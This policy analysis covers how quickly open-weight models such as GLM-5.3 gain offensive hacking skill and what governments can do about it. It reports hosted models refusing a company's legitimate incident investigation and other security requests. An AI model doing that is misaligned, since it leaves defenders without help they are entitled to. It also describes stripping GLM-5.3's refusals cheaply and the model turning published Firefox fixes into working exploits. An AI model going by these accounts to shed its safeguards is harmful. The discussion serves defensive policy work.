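A finding about GLM-5.2 applies only to the training it had received by June. In the Japanese institute's ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.2 never took full control of the target, while GLM-5.3, released two months later on the same base, did so on seven tasks. According to 日本時事新聞, the institute had limited its reassuring October 2 finding to the time of its evaluation. But a company planning its defences also needs to know when to stop relying on such a finding. At Z.ai's pace, a finding about a leading model should probably expire after two months, or as soon as the developer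 announces a successor.

### From a published model to what others make of it

The easiest change to predict is the loss of refusals. Anthropic found that developers had published versions of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed within days of its release, according to Donweb. Anthropic's team made one on its first attempt for about $4,400. On one public test, the refusal rate fell from over 90% to about 3%, with almost no loss of ability. A government can safely assume that a leading open-weight model will be available without refusals soon after its release.

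It is much harder to predict how much skill further training will add. It improved gpt-oss's hacking ability only a little and that of GLM-5.2's base model a great deal, but a criminal group might not be able to repeat the training Z.ai did. There is also little public evidence that outsiders are trying. GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page lists 37 compressed versions and only three that someone has trained further, although a person building a private hacking tool would be unlikely to upload it.

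People can also get more out of a model without changing its weights. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each new version of Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, publishes the code of its security fixes before the fixes reach users, and the model used that code to find the flaws. It compromised all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, each time by building a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

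Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on experiments and building a realistic test environment, so a newcomer could not have repeated the work for $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

ExploitBench would have been a poor guide to these results. The software flaws in it come from the engine that Chrome uses, but similar attacks on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about $100,000 on computing. Japan's institute had warned that taking control of the engine alone is not the same as breaking into a browser. That was true for Chrome, but Firefox, which has a different engine, was vulnerable.

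### How much warning is left

The useful warning time, W, is what remains of the lag after officials have tested a model and defenders have prepared:

W = L − T − D

L is the lag between the closed-weight model and the open-weight model that matches it, T is the time officials take to test and publish, and D is the time defenders need. The time to spare, W, is L − T − D. The shortest lag AISI gives is four months, or about 122 days. CAISI took 31 days to test GLM-5.2 and publish the results. If a company needs 90 days to replace outdated software and restrict access to its network, W is 122 − 31 − 90, or one day. With a seven-month lag of about 214 days, the company would have 93 days to spare.

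The next table uses the actual dates of four warnings. It counts the days from each warning to the release of the weights, then subtracts the same assumed 90 days of preparation.

| Warning | Published | Weights released | Days of notice | Days left after preparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview | April 7 | GLM-5.3, about August 28 | 143 | 53 |
| CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which includes Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score | July 17 | GLM-5.3, about August 28 | 42 | −48 |
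| UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 | July 23 | Kimi K3, due by July 27 | 4 | −86 |
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 | September 17 | GLM-5.3, about August 28 | −20 | −110 |

Only a company that began preparing soon after Anthropic's announcement would have finished in time. That announcement was also the hardest warning to use for planning. Anthropic expected the skill to spread "eventually", as Fasano and colleagues later put it, and AISI didn't publish its estimate of the lag until July.

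Testing open-weight models faster would have helped only a little. Even if CAISI had published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on the day Z.ai announced the model, defenders would have had only 14 days' notice. A warning that gives them months to prepare therefore has to come from tests of closed-weight models. Tests of open-weight models then show whether the warning was right.

Once an open-weight model can build attacks, defenders also have to act faster on every new software fix. GLM-5.3 took 12 to 48 hours to build a Firefox attack, while Mozilla releases updates weekly. An attacker who starts on the day of a release could have a working attack within two days and use it for at least five more before the next update. Ament and colleagues recommend shipping fixes sooner and keeping the code for each fix private until its release.

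### Thresholds, recipients and records

A test result is little use as a warning unless someone has decided in advance which score matters, who must be told and what that person will do. Public health agencies already work this way. The World Health Organization's guidance on meningitis in Africa sets two thresholds for a district of 30,000 to 100,000 people. Three suspected cases per 100,000 people in a week trigger investigation and preparation, and ten trigger mass vaccination. Local officials therefore don't have to argue during an outbreak about whether it is serious enough to act on.

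A similar rule for hacking could use the number of ExploitBench tasks on which a model takes full control of the target. When a closed-weight model first does this on ten of the 41 tasks, the national cybersecurity agency would tell browser makers to prepare a faster release schedule within three months. When an open-weight model first does it on one task, the agency would tell them to switch to the faster schedule.

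The July 23 assessment of Kimi K3 reported that the leading closed-weight models completed 20 tasks on average, well above the first threshold. GLM-5.3, which completed seven in the Japanese tests, passed the second. But only 36 days separated the Kimi K3 assessment from the release of GLM-5.3's weights, less than half the time the browser makers would have had to prepare. The agency would have needed to test the closed-weight models in April and act on the results immediately. These thresholds are also easy to choose now that the results are known, whereas an agency setting them in advance would have had to guess.

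Governments have published parts of such a system. NTIA's 2024 grid ties responses to levels of risk, but only as an illustration. EU law requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model meets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. However, the threshold measures computing rather than ability, and would probably have put GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in the same class. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks from AI.

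Neither AISI's study of the lag nor the Kimi K3 assessment gives a score at which anyone would act. AISI's study repeats the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to improve basic security and use AI for defence, which is sound but would apply at almost any score. The US may have unpublished thresholds, since its process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models is classified.

An agency also needs a record of its false alarms and the developments it missed, which requires forecasts that can turn out to be wrong. In April, Chmura wrote that attacks on known but unpatched flaws were likely to increase over the next months. She didn't say how large the increase would be or give a deadline, so her forecast would be hard to mark right or wrong. Anyone could check a forecast such as "An open-weight model will match Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by November 7."

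The record should keep forecasts of a new ability separate from forecasts of any harm that follows. A warning that open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview at building exploits would have been correct, but a warning of a wave of serious attacks might have looked like a false alarm. On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that anything had changed, according to Donweb, though he thought the real answer would take years to emerge.

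CrowdStrike lists GLM-5.3 among the tools of the attacker behind the South Korean bank breaches, but that doesn't establish how much the model contributed. Defenders may also have prevented some attacks by acting on Anthropic's warning, in which case the small number of attacks would be a sign that the warning worked. Health agencies can check their thresholds against years of weekly figures from many districts, but AI testers have only a few important model releases a year to learn from, so they will not know their rate of false alarms for a long time.

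### Objections to forecasting from tests

A lag measured in the past can change without notice. In June, Pukar Hamal of the security company SecurityPal AI argued that China lacked the advanced chips and data to build a competitive frontier model, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 without building a new base model, so a shortage of chips may have held it back less than he expected. He could still be right about the next step, since the best closed-weight model scored 78.0% in Z.ai's own ExploitBench results, far above GLM-5.3. Officials should recalculate the lag after each major release and plan for the short end of the range, because preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late.

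Open-weight developers may also owe some of their speed to distillation, in which case the lag could grow if American companies found a way to stop it. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 argued that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, but Z.ai is unlikely to have distilled that model, because Anthropic had given it only to selected defenders. Z.ai could still have distilled other closed-weight models.

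Developers can disrupt a forecast by keeping abilities secret. If Anthropic had waited until July 7 to reveal Mythos Preview, the notice that model gave would have shrunk from 143 days to 52. GPT-5.5 would still have given defenders some warning, since it made a similar jump in April. An open-weight developer could likewise leave hacking scores out of its announcement. Agencies that test closed-weight models before release can partly solve the problem of late disclosure by those models' developers, because the agencies can start counting before the public knows the model exists.

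Finally, attackers can use published scores to choose which model to download. The government tests of GLM-5.3 added little to that risk because Z.ai had already published the model's CyberGym and ExploitBench scores, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. CAISI's assessment came out 34 days after Z.ai's announcement.

The objection is stronger when testers discover an ability that the developer hasn't advertised. They can then follow the practice of security researchers, who report a new software flaw first to the people who can fix it. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished Firefox flaw to Mozilla and published their results three days after Mozilla released a fix on October 27. Testers can't wait long with an open-weight model, because attackers can download it and run the public benchmarks themselves.

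## What governments can do when a model cannot be recalled

To recall a car, the manufacturer looks up the registered owners, writes to them and repairs the cars they bring in. None of this works for a downloaded AI model. Nobody has a list of the copies, a copy can run without contacting its developer, and an owner who likes the model has no reason to give it up. Even an owner who deletes the file in front of an inspector may have kept another copy.

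Closed-weight models can be recalled, as a US Commerce Department order to Anthropic showed in June 2026. The order required a licence before any foreign person could have access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. This cut off more people than the order covered, but Anthropic could carry it out alone.

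### The EU's recall power

The EU's AI Act nevertheless includes a recall power. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Lawfare calls the last of these the most extreme case. A provider that ignores such a request risks the same maximum fine as one that refuses an evaluation.

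The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Withdrawal means stopping a system from reaching the market, and recall means getting it back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider of published weights can withdraw its model in this sense, but it can't recall the copies.

If the Commission made such a request about GLM-5.3, Z.ai could take down its official download, stop selling access to the model in Europe and keep the next version off the European market. But it could not delete copies on other people's private servers. Z.ai also published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute them, so a German company that already had the file could presumably keep hosting it unless the Commission found a separate legal ground to stop it. A fine would deter Z.ai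 only to the extent that it values its European business.

Article 93 is likely to be more useful before a release than after. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. Z.ai promised to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, but it could have changed its mind at any time. A binding commitment could have set the length of the delay and the tests Z.ai had to run. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 against any open-weight model.

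### Repairing software first

A government that can't remove a model used to attack software can help repair the software. The largest published repair effort is Project Glasswing, the early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic runs it, but consulted the US government before expanding it.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software between early April and May 22. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

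Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and published figures for each stage of the work:

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
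| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Some reports skipped the checking stage because maintainers asked for them unchecked. Only 14% of the serious bugs Anthropic reported had a known fix. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

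In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the small number of fixes suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. The lack of detail does weaken the evidence, although publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers. A more ordinary explanation for the low number of fixes is that researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and many of those periods had barely begun. For the last bugs counted in May, the 90 days ended on August 20, about a week before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Another 827 confirmed bugs were still waiting to be reported in May, so their maintainers would have had less time before that release.

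Companies that repaired their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Opus 4.7, a commercially available model. The shortage is therefore mainly in people who can check and repair other people's software. A government could probably achieve more by paying open-source maintainers than by paying for more bugs to be found.

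Governments can also order their own agencies to install fixes. In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began listing flaws that attackers were already using, and gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with most new ones. That is a long time when GLM-5.3 can turn a published Firefox fix into an attack within two days. The attacks on Firefox in September and October came after Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws, so even that many fixes did not make the browser safe. Some protections don't depend on a particular fix, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or keeping logs that reveal an intruder.

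### Advisories

A government can issue a public advisory quickly and cheaply, but the advisory's value depends on whether readers can act on it. On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice to American water utilities, lists the six companies that the advisory names: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

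The advisory is about distillation, not the danger of the published models. The agencies allege that the companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). American developers can use such a warning to look for suspicious accounts. If they succeed, the next Chinese models might improve more slowly. But GLM-5.3 had already been available for about 11 days when the advisory was issued, and a hospital worried about that model would have learned little from it about which software to update first. There is no public evidence yet that the advisory has reduced distillation.

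An advisory must reach defenders before attackers have the model, and it must name the systems that need work. The cybersecurity authorities of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a general call to act in June. That call came earlier and was meant for a much wider audience, but general advice is easier to put off.

### Blocking DeepSeek's app

Governments moved quickly against DeepSeek's app in early 2025. On January 30, ten days after DeepSeek published R1, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices within the following week. In mid-February, South Korea's privacy regulator had the app removed from the country's app stores, though people who already had it could keep using it.

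These measures mainly addressed personal data, where they had some effect. DeepSeek revised its privacy terms for Korean users, and new downloads resumed in late April. Removing the app from an agency's phones also stops staff from typing official documents into it on those phones.

None of this took R1's weights away from anyone. Microsoft added R1 to its own cloud service on January 29, the day before the Italian order. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app. Microsoft could reasonably do both because the app sent data to DeepSeek and Microsoft's copy of the model did not. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites rose steeply over the following months.

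The bans could not have stopped people from using the weights to commit crimes. In autumn 2026, someone attacked South Korean financial firms, reportedly with the help of a DeepSeek model. Removing an app from Korean app stores would not have hindered an attacker who had downloaded the model.

A purchasing rule, such as the proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, can go further than an app ban by covering the model itself, wherever it runs. It could protect agencies from a model that is easy to hijack. But the House Homeland Security Committee warns that replacing a model can take months of work, so a sudden ban could disrupt services that people rely on. Congress is also considering a gentler approach, a bill that would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill advanced in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new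 bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It might change which model a bank buys, but criminals could ignore it.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, which can remove files. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber", meaning that its refusals had been removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that the same user still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as abliterated, uncensored or similar. The company did not explain why it had removed one and left the others. There is no sign that a government asked for the removal.

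Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems, but a model without refusals may have other uses. The developer of Heretic, a tool that removes refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine". Taking a model down also does little to stop a skilled attacker, who can easily make another copy. But Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey pointed out that being able to remove safeguards is different from offering the result to everyone. Taking down copies advertised for attacks probably reduces casual misuse. Removing every altered model, however, would also deprive safety researchers of the models they need to measure what a model can do when it does not refuse.

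Cloud companies have some control over who uses the largest open-weight models, because running them takes a server that few people own. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. A criminal might then have to steal an account, buy hardware or rent from a foreign cloud company. The rule would have the least effect on smaller models, which run on a laptop, and it would become less effective as developers make small models more capable.

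### Checks outside AI

Some misuse requires materials that a model can't supply. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus from a digital genetic sequence usually needs DNA, which specialised companies make to order. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Both checks work the same way whether the design came from an open-weight model, a closed-weight one or a textbook.

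Screening software still has to keep up with AI. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software often failed to recognise them. The researchers told the software's makers before publishing, and the repaired software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. The team did not make the toxins, so the result does not show how many working weapons the screening would stop.

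Coverage matters as much as accuracy when screening DNA orders, because a buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen. The US AI Action Plan of 2025 called for federally funded institutions to buy only from suppliers that screen, which leaves out privately funded buyers. False alarms can also delay legitimate research. Screening still seems to me a better use of effort than trying to find every copy of a biology model, because there are far fewer DNA companies than computers.

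### The developer's next release

A government that can't change a published model may still influence the next one. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that a Chinese developer will sometimes accept a limit on its own release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. There is no public evidence that government testing persuaded Z.ai to wait.

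Published tests could affect a developer's reputation with customers. CAISI's tests suggest that GLM-5.2 is harder to hijack than other Chinese models, but Z.ai may have been responding to customers or its own research, so the scores alone don't show that CAISI's testing was the reason. Giving the developer details of a failed safeguard at least makes it easier to fix.

Trade restrictions have achieved less. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, which limits what American companies may export to it. It has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The restriction may have slowed the company down, but it did not stop Americans from downloading the models. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to add more Chinese companies to the list.

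Beijing has far more direct power over these developers. Uren reported in July that the government was considering export restrictions that might include open-weight models. But the draft that China's commerce ministry published in October exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

### How the measures compare

The ratings below are rough judgements based on these cases, since hardly anyone has measured the effects.

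| Measure | Speed | Share of the model's users reached | Effect on a determined attacker | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal under Article 93 | Probably months | New users of the official download or service in the EU | Almost none | High for customers of the official service |
| Repairing software | Days to months for each flaw | None, but protects everyone who installs the fix | Large for that flaw | Low |
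| Early access to closed-weight models | Immediate for those admitted | None, but about 200 organisations were due to benefit from Glasswing | Indirect, through repairs | Low, though small organisations miss out |
| Advisories | Days to weeks | Those who read them and act | None unless defenders act | Low |
| Blocking an app | Days | Most casual users of that service in one country | Almost none | Moderate |
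| Bans on government devices and in contracts | Days for devices, months for contracts | Officials and contractors | None | High if a model is already in use |
| Removal from hosting sites | Hours to days | People looking for a ready-made copy | Small | Low for attack versions, higher if researchers lose access |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Months to set up | Users who rent large servers | Moderate at best | Moderate |
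| Screening DNA orders | Already in place at some companies | Anyone who orders from those companies | Potentially large | Some delayed orders |
| Influence on the next release | Months | Users of the next model | Small if the old model is good enough | A later release |

Measures that reach many of a model's users mostly reach the people who are easiest to influence. Repairs and DNA screening do more against determined attackers because they work without the attackers' cooperation.

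### Control, resilience or openness

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution about open release, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wants the United States to publish more models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Both companies have money at stake, because Anthropic competes with open-weight models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them and has agreed to buy Hugging Face.

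Glasswing is the best evidence for control before release. Defenders could use Mythos Preview to search for flaws for almost five months before Z.ai published a comparable model, and they had that time only because Anthropic had kept the weights private. Fasano and colleagues call this a head start and acknowledge that it is over. Control could not stop a company in another country from catching up. A licensing system would also face a legal dispute in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and advises lawmakers to include free-speech protections anyway.

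Tom Uren argued in Lawfare in June that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He recommends better security in government and business, and less reliance on export bans and compulsory safeguards. GLM-5.3's release two months later supports his view that such models would spread, although running it still takes far more than a desktop computer.

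In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April. A rush of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view that open-weight models speed up an existing problem, but admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" might be the wrong word. The disclosures don't settle whether he was right, because a successful effort to find and fix old flaws would also produce many of them. Lambert took reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working, but those teams would have had a harder time if attackers had got the model in April.

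Others think restrictions would mainly hurt defenders. Their best example is Hugging Face's response to the intrusion by OpenAI's models in July. The company first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked its investigation, while "the attacker was bound by no usage policy", according to a company account quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar experience in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from the company's team. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues more broadly that openness prevents a few companies from controlling the technology.

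The Hugging Face case is strong evidence that defenders need a model that won't refuse them in an emergency, but weaker evidence against every limit on publishing weights. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation but could not build the complete exploits that GLM-5.3 later could, so a rule that held back only GLM-5.3 would have left Hugging Face with the model it used. Anthropic also has a programme that lifts some safeguards for verified security professionals. This helps companies that enrol in advance, but a company that has not enrolled before it discovers an intruder may not have time to apply.
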